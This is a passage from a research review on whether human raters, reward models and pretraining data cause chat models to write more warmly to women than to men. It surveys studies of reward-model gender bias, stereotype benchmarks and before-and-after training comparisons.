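Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave PRISM's participants no definition of a good response, and Bai and colleagues similarly left "helpful" open to interpretation. Written guidelines might weaken a gender preference by telling raters to ignore tone, or strengthen it by telling them to reward a tone suited to the recipient. AI companies disclose little about their instructions to raters, so it is hard to tell which kind of guideline is more common.

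Asking raters about their preferences is unlikely to settle the matter. PRISM's participants said in advance how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them. Chen and colleagues found that participants who valued a quality more did not reliably give higher ratings to replies with the matching features in the text, although they tended to favour models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. A rater could sincerely say that letters to women and men should be equally warm, and still choose differently when comparing actual letters.

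### AI raters

Haste and fatigue can't explain a language model's ratings, but learned associations between women and warmth still could. UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets that Cheng and colleagues analysed, consists of AI ratings. Its preferred answers were also less warm on average, so AI raters show no obvious general preference for warmth either.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested whether AI raters agree more with some groups of people than with others. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate the POPQUORN emails for politeness, using three prompts, and checked how often the models gave the same rating as each human. The models agreed with men slightly less often than with other raters. Across this and three other datasets on offensive or toxic language, the estimated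 chance of agreeing with any demographic group stayed between 46% and 55%. How much people disagreed about a text predicted whether a model would match a given rater far better than the rater's demographic group did.

Replacing human raters with these models would therefore probably not shift politeness ratings far towards women's or men's views. Like POPQUORN, though, this comparison is between groups of raters. An AI rater could agree equally with women and men and still prefer a warmer letter for a recipient called Anna than for one called Tom.

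## Gender preferences inside reward models

In RLHF, raters influence the assistant through the reward model. If raters favor warmer messages when the recipient is a woman, and the assistant learns this from them, the reward model's scores should show the preference. Reward models are also much easier to test than people, because a researcher can use one to score thousands of letters without recruiting anyone.

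Scores can stand in for raters only if they predict what raters choose. Bai and colleagues checked this for Anthropic's reward models, which they call preference models. When they trained a model only on comparisons of helpfulness, the difference between two answers' scores accurately predicted how often workers chose the higher-scoring one. A difference of 0.1 should therefore correspond to a preference of about 52.5%, as weak as the preferences that are hard to measure in people. The predictions were accurate across their data as a whole but could be less accurate for an uncommon request, such as a letter to a sister.

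### Why one answer is not enough

The simplest test is to score the same answer under two gender cues, for example the same warm email as a reply to a request about Anna and to one about Tom. This can be misleading, as these invented scores show:

| | Letter to Anna | Letter to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Warm closing | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Neutral closing | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Extra reward for warmth | 0.4 | 0.2 |

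Warmth adds 0.4 to the score of a letter to Anna and only 0.2 to that of a letter to Tom. Only this difference affects the log-odds gap. By the training formula given earlier, with a β of 10, the extra 0.2 for Anna would add 2 to the gap. A researcher who tested only the warm letter would see a higher score for Tom and wrongly conclude that the reward model rewards warmth more towards men, because the neutral letter also scores higher for Tom, by even more.

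A full test therefore needs a warm and a neutral answer, each scored for a woman and for a man. None of the studies below does this with messages to a recipient. They test other ways gender can affect a reward model's scores, so they are only indirect evidence about the politeness gap.

### Anthropic's check in 2022

Bai and colleagues tested for gender bias with short dialogues in which a user asks for the missing word in a sentence such as "The CEO was a", and the assistant answers with a gendered term. They used 76 occupations, the present and past tense, and 12 matched pairs of terms, such as "mother" and "father" or "guy" and "gal". They compared the score differences between matched terms with those between terms for the same gender, such as "gentleman" and "boyfriend". Scores varied at least as much within a gender as between genders, and they concluded that their models had no substantial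 bias.

This comparison could miss a small but consistent bias. "The CEO was a gentleman" sounds much more natural than "The CEO was a boyfriend", so scores are bound to vary widely within a gender. If the differences between matched terms had a standard deviation of 1 and the female term scored 0.1 lower on average, the two distributions would look almost the same. The average difference over all 1,824 matched sentences would reveal the bias, since chance would typically move it by only about 0.02 if the sentences were independent.

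A bias of 0.1 could still have mattered, because training can amplify a small difference in scores. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can limit this, but Bai and colleagues set theirs at only 0.001 and thought it probably had very little effect. Their check was also about which noun completes a sentence, which has little to do with tone.

### Answers that begin "I am a woman"

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They trained reward models from seven language models and tested them by adding "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of an answer. Their training data included the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected and data from four Reddit forums in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, covering legal advice, human resources, academia and simple explanations. That dataset pairs comments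 on the same post and uses upvotes to determine which one people preferred.

The reward models take two answers together as input and pick the better one. If the answers are identical except for the added sentence, an unbiased model should pick each about half the time. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on the legal advice forum picked the answer with "I am a woman" over the one with "I am a man" 90% of the time, and over the one with no added sentence 99% of the time.

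These percentages show how consistent the preference is, but not how strong. When nothing else differs, even a tiny preference can decide every case. A better measure of strength is whether the added sentence can make the model pick a worse answer. Without any additions, this model agreed with the Reddit votes 79% of the time. The added sentences changed its accuracy as follows:

| Added to the preferred comment | Added to the other comment | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
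|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman" | Nothing | +9.0 |
| Nothing | "I am a woman" | −18.0 |
| "I am a man" | Nothing | +1.6 |
| Nothing | "I am a man" | −3.7 |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a man" | +5.8 |
| "I am a man" | "I am a woman" | −9.2 |

On the human resources forum, accuracy fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing, when "I am a man" was added to the preferred comment and "I am a woman" to the other.

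To find the source of the preference, Kumar and colleagues also asked the original language models, before any reward training, which of two answers was better. These models differed in which added sentences they favoured. After training on Reddit comparisons, all the reward models except the smallest favoured "I am a woman". The researchers left the smallest out of this analysis because it was so inaccurate. They concluded that the bias came mainly from the preference data. The results on Anthropic's comparisons fit this conclusion, because the pattern changed with the data. Answers with neither sentence did best, and "I am a woman" did at least as well as "I am a man". Language models wrote the answers in that dataset, so claiming to be a man or a woman would have been out of place.

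This is good evidence that preference data can give reward models a shared gender preference, but it doesn't show that raters want more warmth for women. Upvoting a Reddit comment is different from comparing two drafts as a paid rater, and "I am a woman" describes the writer of the answer, not the reader. Training an assistant on these scores would reward it for claiming to be a woman, but not for treating women more gently.

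Kumar and colleagues also reduced the bias by changing the training data. For each comparison, they added three copies with randomly chosen pairs of prefixes and kept the same answer as the winner. A Llama 2 reward model trained on the enlarged dataset had almost no preference between "woman" and "man". Prefixes affected its accuracy much less, and its accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed. Training with prefixes about race also weakened the gender effect, though less than training with prefixes about gender did.

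A developer could treat recipients the same way, by copying each comparison of letters to Anna, changing the name to Tom and keeping the same winner. This would teach the reward model to reward warmth equally in letters to either of them, even if the raters didn't.

### The same answer to a woman and to a man

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) varied gender in the request rather than the answer, as in the politeness gap. They made pairs of requests that differed only in whether they described someone as male or female, and kept those where gender shouldn't affect the answer. A language model wrote 16 answers to each request, and a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored every answer under both versions of the request. The researchers analysed only answers without gendered words, so the text was exactly the same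 both times.

The same answer scored higher under the male version of the prompt in 73.8% of comparisons, by 0.24 points on average. Most of this apparent bias in favour of men is a bonus that every answer to the male version receives, and this shared bonus cancels out in training.

Part of the difference doesn't cancel, because answers written for the male version gained 0.38 points when scored under it instead of the female version, while answers written for the female version gained only 0.09 from the same switch. Each answer therefore gets a bonus of about 0.15 points under the request it was written for, apart from the male version's general advantage. If two answers were otherwise equally good, the usual conversion from scores to preferences would give the one written for the female version a 54% chance of winning under that version and a 46% chance under the male version.

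The answers contained no gendered words, but something about them suited one version of the request better than the other. It could be warmth, or it could be subject matter or level of detail. Demir and colleagues didn't compare warm and neutral answers directly.

They did examine tone after using this reward model in training. Their starting model had learned to follow instructions from 10,000 examples that never mentioned people, and it treated groups much alike. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it scored lower on "tonal neutrality", LLM judges' rating of whether warmth, formality, directness and hedging would stay the same if the person's group changed. Optimising for a standard reward model can therefore make tone depend more on the person's group. However, the scores combine gender with race and don't show which group got the warmer answers. Each judge also saw only one answer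 and had to imagine the one for another group.

### Stereotypes and pronouns

If a gendered reward comes from preference data, reward models trained on similar data should favor the same gender. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models, including 16 dedicated reward models, and got different results from two tests.

The first, StereoSet, gives a sentence about a person and two possible continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. On its 242 gender items, 12 of the 16 reward models significantly favoured the stereotype, and none significantly favoured the opposite. The effect was moderate. The five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied most closely scored the stereotype higher in 52% to 67% of pairs.

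The second, WinoGender, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "The technician told the customer that she could pay with cash" and the same sentence with "he". Six reward models tended to score the male version higher, four tended to score the female version higher, and six had no clear preference. At the extremes, one model scored the male version higher in 78% of 240 pairs, and another scored the female version higher in 77%.

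Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute the pronoun preferences largely to individual training runs rather than to a systematic pattern in the preference data. They reason that the models learned from partly overlapping data, so a consistent preference in those data should have given them similar preferences. A comparison of two models built on Llama 3.1 supports this especially well. Skywork's 8B reward model chose the male pronoun in 73% of pairs, while INF-ORM-70B, which was trained on data from Skywork's set with added labels for how much better each winning answer was, showed no significant preference.

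*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement between reward models over users' psychological states. The user's profile changed the score each model gave the same answer, but in opposite directions for different models. These shifts, like most of the male advantage in Demir and colleagues' test, don't necessarily affect training, though.

One weakness in the case for run-specific preferences is that the models differ not only in the training run but also in size, training method and, often, base model. Even INF-ORM is almost nine times as large as Skywork's 8B model. To show that chance in a training run is responsible, researchers would have to train the same model on the same data several times.

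The pronoun test is also unstable. When the researchers added an instruction to complete the sentence, 9–32% of decisions changed, and Skywork's preference for male pronouns fell from 73% to 61%. Scoring the same text in a different batch size changed 2–20% of decisions, because tiny rounding differences can reverse a decision when the scores are close. Some of the disagreement between models is therefore probably measurement noise.

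Reward models could also differ in their preference for "he" or "she" while sharing a stereotype about women. ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, had almost no pronoun preference but the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models studied closely. Across all 16 reward models, how strong a model's preference was on one test didn't significantly predict how strong it was on the other. A developer who ran only the pronoun test could wrongly conclude that a reward model had no gender bias.

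The politeness gap is more like the StereoSet result, since it ran in the same direction in all 13 chat models audited by Pauli and colleagues. If quirks of individual training runs caused the gap, some models would probably be warmer to men. A stereotype shared by most reward models could produce a consistent gap, but StereoSet concerns descriptions of people and doesn't measure how politely a writer addresses them. The shared stereotype also might not have come from raters.

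### "Love" and "freedom"

Developers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, and training the result on preference data. The reward model therefore starts with the language model's associations. Christian and colleagues tested how much of them remains after this training.

The researchers studied ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. They used 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst. Each reward model scored individual words as possible answers, and the researchers ranked the words by score. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and tested, which lists agency words such as "success" and "skills" and communion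 words such as "love" and "friends".

For questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40–0.43), usually considered a small to medium effect.

The contrast is relative, because communion words scored high in both groups. Christian and colleagues found that the ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma group, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama group.

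The preference data alone can't explain the difference. In earlier work, two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then looked at the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Gemma gave relatively higher probabilities to communion words and Llama to agency words, in both the instruction-tuned and base versions. The pattern was therefore present before any preference training.

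They confirmed the difference by working backwards from the training formula. If one model were the result of applying preference training to another, the reward for an answer would be proportional to

log(probability in the second model / probability in the first model)

plus a constant for each request. This makes it possible to calculate which reward would turn Gemma into Llama, even though nobody trained Llama that way. A word that neither model would ever use can still have a large ratio, so Christian and colleagues multiplied each log ratio by the word's average probability in the two models. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models. The difference between the two words generally grew with model size.

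### How much preference data removes the difference

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models, starting from the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the same data and settings for both, and saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps to see how the rankings changed.

In training on about 77,000 comparisons collected by Skywork, the difference between the Gemma and Llama reward models was largest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved copies as the models moved towards each other, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without disappearing. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

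They also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The source of the data mattered little, but more data reduced the difference, and removing most of it seemed to require roughly 100,000 comparisons.

Two exceptions suggest that 100,000 comparisons aren't always enough to remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and the difference between Qwen and Llama persisted at the largest amount of data. Two public reward models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, also still differed widely after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its associations.

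Google and Meta had already post-trained the language models used in these training experiments, so some of what the reward models inherited could have come from those companies' raters. But the base models show the same pattern, so at least part of it more likely came from pretraining.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues, whose reward models ended up favouring "I am a woman" whatever language model they started from, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. Kumar and colleagues looked at which sentence scored highest, whereas Christian and colleagues measured the remaining distance between models. Models can agree on the top sentence even if they differ in how strongly they favour it, so preference data could determine the direction of a bias while the original language model still affects its size. The Reddit comparisons may also have contained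 an unusually clear pattern for reward models to learn.

### Raters' choices or inherited associations

If the full test showed that a reward model scores warmth more highly in letters to women, the result would fit the rater explanation but wouldn't prove it, because the preference could also come from pretraining. A language model trained on many affectionate letters to women may already associate warmth more strongly with them, and a reward model built from it could keep that association even if raters had no such preference.

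Christian and colleagues showed that reward models can inherit preferences between kinds of words, but not that this happens with gender. Their questions never mentioned a man or a woman, and a reward model that favoured communion words equally for everyone would leave the log-odds gap unchanged. Reward models seem likely to inherit an association between women and one kind of word in the same way, but nobody appears to have tested this for warmth.

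Some of the other results also fit inheritance. Demir and colleagues used a reward model built on Qwen3 8B, and the model that wrote the answers was built on Qwen3 4B, from the same family. An answer written for a man is, almost by definition, one that the writing model was likely to produce for a man. If the reward model inherited similar associations, it would score that answer higher under the male request even if no rater had preferred it.

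Ghazaryan and Dönmez also tested 11 assistants trained directly on preferences, with methods such as DPO. Researchers can calculate an implicit reward for these models from how much preference training raised or lowered the probability of an answer. This comparison largely removes whatever the starting model already favoured. The assistants' scores on gender stereotypes clustered near zero, while most dedicated reward models favoured the stereotype. One would expect this if the stereotype came from pretraining and preference data added little to it. The evidence is only suggestive, because many of these assistants were also older or weaker than the leading reward models.

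Preference data could remove an inherited association between women and warmth. But Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons to overcome most of a general difference between agency and communion, and few comparisons in an ordinary dataset are likely to involve letters to a recipient of known gender. Other comparisons may help, since the rankings of one-word answers about the greatest thing ever changed even though few raters had probably judged such answers. Still, comparisons that never mention gender do little to stop a reward model from treating women and men differently.

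An inherited association could also affect the assistant twice, because developers often build the assistant and the reward model from similar language models. In the earlier example, the model closes 10% of letters to women warmly and 5% of letters to men. If its reward model inherited an extra reward of 0.1 for warmth towards women only, training with a β of 10 would raise the rate for women to 23% and leave the rate for men at 5%. The log-odds gap would grow from 0.75 to 1.75 during preference training, even though no rater had favoured warmth towards women.

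## The same models before and after preference training

If raters' judgements add to the politeness gap, a model should have a larger log-odds gap after preference training than before it. Checking this requires copies of the same model saved before and after that training. The comparison of Llama and Tülu in Pauli and colleagues' audit couldn't check this because it covered only finished models.

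Three studies have compared earlier and later versions of the same model. Their results seem to conflict on whether later training shrinks gender differences, widens them or leaves them unchanged. None measured how warmly a model writes to the recipient of a letter or email, so they are indirect evidence about the politeness gap.

### Stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers

ChatGPT sometimes knows a user's name because its Memory feature saved it from an earlier chat or the user put it in a standing profile. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the name affects the answers. They had models answer each opening message from a set of real chats twice, once for a user with a common woman's name, such as Ashley, and once for one with a common man's name, such as Anthony. The 1.1 million messages covered 66 tasks, from debugging code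 to writing birthday messages.

GPT-4o then judged each pair of answers without being shown which name went with which answer. It assessed whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. For example, one user asked for "5 simple projects for ece". If the model suggests early childhood education projects to Ashley and electrical and computer engineering projects to Anthony, the pair may count as a stereotype.

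Because models' answers vary, the opposite pairing also occurs by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. This net rate is zero if the name makes no difference. In the finished models, it was below 0.1% for random chats. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%. GPT-4o's ratings correlated closely with human raters' on a sample of about 50 pairs (r = 0.86).

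To study the effect of reinforcement learning, Eloundou and colleagues compared four models after supervised fine-tuning with their final versions. They used 19 sets of requests, 18 from tasks that had shown bias and one from a random sample of chats. The net rate of stereotypes fell in all of them. For each model, the researchers plotted each task's final rate against its earlier rate and fitted a line through the points.

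| Model | Slope of the line | Stereotypes left, as a share of the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.37 | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.31 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.08 | 8% |

The shares summarise many tasks, so the drop for a single task could be larger or smaller. OpenAI may also have made other fixes after supervised fine-tuning, and the comparison would include their effects.

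These results are evidence against the idea that preference training generally makes models treat women and men more differently. But they don't show that training weakened the link between gender and the answer. Asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o mini before reinforcement learning told a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants, and a user named Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. A reward for correct answers could cause this change even if no rater thought about gender.

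The same thing can happen with the net rate. Suppose a request has only two kinds of answer, one stereotypically feminine and one stereotypically masculine, and the model gives the feminine one to women with probability *w* and to men with probability *m*. The chance of an ordinary stereotype is *w* × (1 − *m*), and the chance of a reversed one is *m* × (1 − *w*). Subtracting gives

net rate = *w* − *m*

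The net rate is the gap between *w* and *m* in percentage points, which can shrink while the log-odds gap stays the same. If *w* is 30% and *m* is 20%, the net rate is 10%. If a gender-blind reward then lowers the log-odds of the feminine answer by 2 for everyone, *w* falls to 5.5% and *m* to 3.3%. The net rate is now 2.2%, about a fifth of what it was. The fitted slope for OpenAI's four models together was similar, at 0.21, so a reward that ignored gender could in principle explain the whole drop.

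In the finished GPT-4o mini, reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as ordinary ones. In the two-answer case, dividing the ordinary rate by the reversed rate, instead of subtracting, gives the odds for women divided by the odds for men. The logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds gap, is about 2.3, so the remaining stereotypes are rare but depend strongly on the name. The same ratio for the earlier version would show whether training reduced the underlying gap or only made stereotyped answers rarer for everyone.

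### Tone in ChatGPT's answers

Eloundou and colleagues looked for differences in tone as well as stereotypes, which are mostly about content. They gave GPT-4o samples of answers and had it propose features that might distinguish those for women from those for men. They then used it to judge which answer in each pair had more of each feature, counting ties as half for each side.

Across 100,000 random chats, the finished GPT-4o mini's answers to women were more "positive and encouraging" than its answers to men in only 50.3% of pairs, and used simpler language in 52.1%. In both comparisons, 50% would mean no difference.

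The differences were larger for some tasks. In career advice, the woman's answer was friendlier in 53.5% of pairs and more empathetic in 52.2%. In restaurant recommendations, the woman's answer was more emotive in 52.5%. Men got the more formal answer in 52.7% of pairs about companies and 52.4% of those about performance reviews. More warmth and less formality toward women is a familiar combination, but the lower formality differs from Islam's finding that Llama 3.3 wrote more formally to women. However, Islam studied messages to an audience, while OpenAI studied answers to users.

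When GPT-4o instead rated each answer separately from 1 to 5 for "tone and politeness", the averages for women and men didn't differ significantly. A whole-number scale could easily miss such a small difference, but the pairwise comparisons may exaggerate it. GPT-4o's judgements matched people's less closely on features of style than on stereotypes, with correlations of 0.48 for simple language and 0.67 for technical terms. The researchers considered GPT-4o oversensitive to such features and expected people's judgements to be even closer to 50%.

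All these tone results come from the finished model, so they show that a small difference remained after reinforcement learning, but not whether that training had made it smaller or larger. The comparison of earlier and later versions included recommendation letters and cover letters, but it measured stereotypes in them rather than warmth. It left out the two most relevant of the 66 tasks, composing professional emails and writing birthday messages.

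### Sympathy and blame for users who behave badly

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, measured how sympathetically a model responds to a user who has treated someone badly, which is closer to warmth. Their test, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 conflicts, each written in the first person with a male and a female version. In one, a user who trains with a partner for bird-mimicry competitions admits to secretly listening to the partner's practice recordings and asks whether the reaction was reasonable.

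In intimate conflicts, the two versions differ in the partner's gender as well as the user's, because "I am a woman" goes with a boyfriend and "I am a man" goes with a girlfriend. In public conflicts, such as taking credit for a coworker's work, only the user's gender changes.

Ten chat models responded, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Gemini 3 Pro then acted as the judge. It counted punitive words, which condemn the user, and therapeutic words, which express empathy or put the behaviour in context. It also estimated how much of each answer empathised with the user, how much instructed or accused the user, and whether the user got all the blame. Averaged over the ten models, the gaps were as follows:

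| Measure | Intimate conflicts | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic words | 1.3 more for women | 0.9 more for women |
| Empathy with the user | 9 points more for women | 4 points more for women |
| Punitive words | 3.3 more for men | 1.2 more for men |
| Instruction or accusation | 14 points more for men | 9 points more for men |
| Full blame | 23 points more for men | 6 points more for men |

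Every model's gap went in the same direction on all five measures, in both kinds of conflict. The 13 models in Pauli and colleagues' audit agreed in a similar way, although here the woman or man is the user.

The larger gaps in intimate conflicts are harder to interpret. A model might be harsher on a man to protect his girlfriend, rather than because it is gentler with female users. The public conflicts avoid this problem and still show a gap in empathy. The judge doesn't seem to be the cause, since GPT-5.4 found a gap in the same direction in 97.5% of the 120 comparisons. Three volunteers with backgrounds in sociology also compared 200 pairs of answers, and their majority choice of the more therapeutic answer matched the judge's 76% of the time.

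### A Qwen model before and after post-training

Si and colleagues studied post-training by giving the same conflicts to Qwen3-4B Base, a small base model from Alibaba, and Qwen3-4B Instruct, a chat model from the same family. The table gives the women's figure minus the men's, so a positive number means the women's figure is higher.

| Gap | Intimate, Base | Intimate, Instruct | Public, Base | Public, Instruct |
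|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic words | +0.81 | +3.73 | +2.32 | +2.82 |
| Empathy (points) | +5.4 | +18.0 | +4.1 | +10.5 |
| Punitive words | +1.08 | −3.32 | −3.19 | −1.21 |
| Instruction or accusation (points) | −13.0 | −25.3 | −1.0 | −6.7 |
| Full blame (points) | −7.5 | −25.6 | −9.9 | −12.9 |

On intimate conflicts, the gap in therapeutic words more than quadrupled and the gap in empathy more than tripled. On public conflicts, the empathy gap more than doubled, but the gap in therapeutic words grew only slightly and the gap in punitive words shrank by more than half.

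The gender gap in answers about intimate conflicts grew partly because the model became more sympathetic to both men and women. The base model used 3.7 therapeutic words per answer to men and 4.5 to women, while the Instruct model used 7.8 and 11.5. The difference in word count more than quadrupled, but the relative gap only about doubled, from 22% more of these words for women to 48% more.

The training formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the empathy gap a gender-blind change could explain. Empathy with men rose from 24.5% to 35.4% of the answer, an increase of about 0.52 in log-odds. The same increase for women would have raised their share from 30.0% to 42.0%, leaving a gap of 6.6 points. Their share actually rose to 53.4%, leaving a gap of 18 points. Most of the final gap therefore seems to come from a change that affected women and men differently. This is only an illustration,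 because the formula applies to the probabilities of answers and these figures are shares of text.

The base model's figures are also unreliable. It used more punitive words towards women on intimate conflicts, but on public ones it used 12.0 per answer towards men, more than any of the ten main models did. A base model isn't trained to answer requests, so it may continue the user's story or keep writing long after a chat model would have stopped, and the word counts don't adjust for length.

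Two other post-trained Qwen3 models of the same size had gaps in therapeutic words of 1.8 and 5.4 on intimate conflicts, with the larger gap in a version that reasons at length before it answers. If all three chat models started from the same base model, differences in post-training can change the size of the gap about threefold. But Alibaba's post-training included more than preference training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether raters, example answers or something else caused the gap's growth.

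### Stereotyped sentences from pretraining onwards

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked bias across more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Their most detailed results are for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers released checkpoints from every stage, including separate ones after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO.

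Models early in pretraining can't reliably answer questions, so the researchers mostly measured the probabilities of sentences from two similar tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. One item pairs the stereotype "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with the same sentence about "diligent" people. The bias score is the percentage of items for which the model gives the stereotyped version a higher length-adjusted probability.

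In OLMo 2 1B, the overall scores rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills. They changed little after that. The scores for the 320 gender items in CrowS-Pairs were:

| Copy of OLMo 2 1B | Stereotyped version preferred |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.9% |
| End of main pretraining | 64.7% |
| End of mid-training (further next-word training) | 62.2% |
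| After supervised fine-tuning | 64.7% |
| After DPO | 65.9% |
| Final model | 65.6% |

DPO raised the score by four items out of 320, too few to distinguish from chance. This is one of the few published comparisons that separate preference training from supervised fine-tuning, and it shows no clear effect on gender stereotypes.

The first row complicates the claim that gender bias emerges early. An untrained model has learned nothing about gender, but it still preferred the stereotyped version in 57% of items, perhaps because of accidental features of the wording. A score of 50% is therefore a poor baseline for this test. Another model, Pythia 1B, scored 57.8% on the gender items before training and 58.4% at the end. Its overall score rose much more, from 43.6% to 55.9%, so the early rise in overall bias may not apply to gender.

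### Word pairs in the training text

If models learn stereotypes by imitation, they should prefer the ones that are most common in their training text. To test this, Yahia and colleagues took samples of the text used to train OLMo and Pythia and measured how often words from the test items occurred close together. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [ P(*u*, *v*) / (P(*u*) × P(*v*)) ]

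Here *u* is the word for the person or group, *v* is the describing word, and P(*u*, *v*) measures how often *v* appears within 40 words of *u*. A PMI of 0 means the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means twice as often. For each item, the researchers subtracted the PMI of the contrasting word from that of the stereotyped word, so the result for the item about Italy is positive if "Italy" is more strongly associated with "lazy" than with "diligent".

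They then compared this difference with the model's preference across all items, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no correlation. From step 2,000 of pretraining onwards, both models tended to prefer stereotypes in items where the text also favoured them. In OLMo, the correlation rose sharply and then stayed about the same through post-training.

This supports the imitation explanation for stereotypes, since the pattern matches the text and appears before any preference training. It doesn't show the same for warmth. None of the items tests whether "Dear" or "Warm regards" is more common in letters to women, and words can occur within 40 words of each other in text that isn't addressed to anyone.

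Changing the training text tests imitation more directly. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models with the same architecture and amount of training but different data, such as web text with stricter filtering or a mixture without computer code. All 25 showed a bias toward gender stereotypes, scoring between 55.0% and 66.6% on CrowS-Pairs and between 64.3% and 69.8% on StereoSet. Removing text from Reddit moved the gender scores on both tests closer to 50%, the score for no bias.

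Reddit may have been a source of the bias, but chance could also explain the change. The researchers examined ten smaller Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's initial values and the order of its training data. Their gender scores varied by 4.4 points on CrowS-Pairs and 4.7 on StereoSet. On StereoSet, that is almost as much as the 5.5-point range across the 25 sets of training data. Each set had only one model, so the study can't separate the effect of Reddit from ordinary variation between training runs. It is safer to conclude that a bias toward gender stereotypes is common to many kinds of training text, so removing a single source is unlikely to eliminate it.

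### Swapping internal states between models

A model could keep the same bias score after post-training even if different internal processes now produced it. Yahia and colleagues investigated this with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state while it reads a sentence. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model on both versions of an item and save its internal states at every word and layer.
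2. Run it again with random noise added to the word for the person or group, such as "Italy". This weakens the preference for the stereotype.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the saved states, and measure how much of the preference returns.

A result of 1 means that restoring the state brings back the whole preference, and 0 means it brings back none. High values show where in the model the preference depends on information about the person or group.

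The researchers did this for earlier and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found similar patterns in both versions of each model. They then restored states from one version in the other. In the first layer, at the word for the person or group, states from the other version worked about as well as the model's own. The results differed by at most 0.024, and no difference was statistically significant.

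The strength of the preference for gender stereotypes also changed little. It rose by 8.1% in OLMo and 2.2% in Qwen and fell by 0.4% in Llama, and only OLMo's change was statistically significant. Post-training therefore seems to have left the mechanism behind these preferences mostly intact. This isn't very surprising, because post-training barely changed the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The typical similarity between corresponding sets of weights was 0.987 or higher in all three models, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

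Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. That may be true of the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped sentences, but OpenAI's results suggest that later training can greatly reduce the stereotypes users see. A chat model can learn not to write a sentence in its answers while still assigning it a higher probability than the alternative when given both.

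### Why the three studies differ

The studies reached different conclusions partly because they measured different behaviour. Eloundou and colleagues mainly measured stereotyped content in answers, Si and colleagues measured sympathy and blame, and Yahia and colleagues measured the probabilities of sentences that someone else had written. After post-training, the same model might stop suggesting childcare projects to Ashley, become more sympathetic to her than to Anthony, and still assign a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence.

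Preference training could affect content and tone differently. Developers and raters know stereotypes are a problem, so they have a reason to reject an answer that steers a woman towards childcare. They have much less reason to reject a kind answer to a woman, especially since they never see the answer a man would have received. A fall in stereotypes is therefore weak evidence that the politeness gap also fell.

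The studies also started from different points:

| Study | Earlier version | Later version | Training in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model | Reinforcement learning and possibly other fixes |
| Si and colleagues | Base model | Chat model | All of post-training |
| Yahia and colleagues | Copies from every stage | Copies from every stage | Each stage separately, for OLMo |

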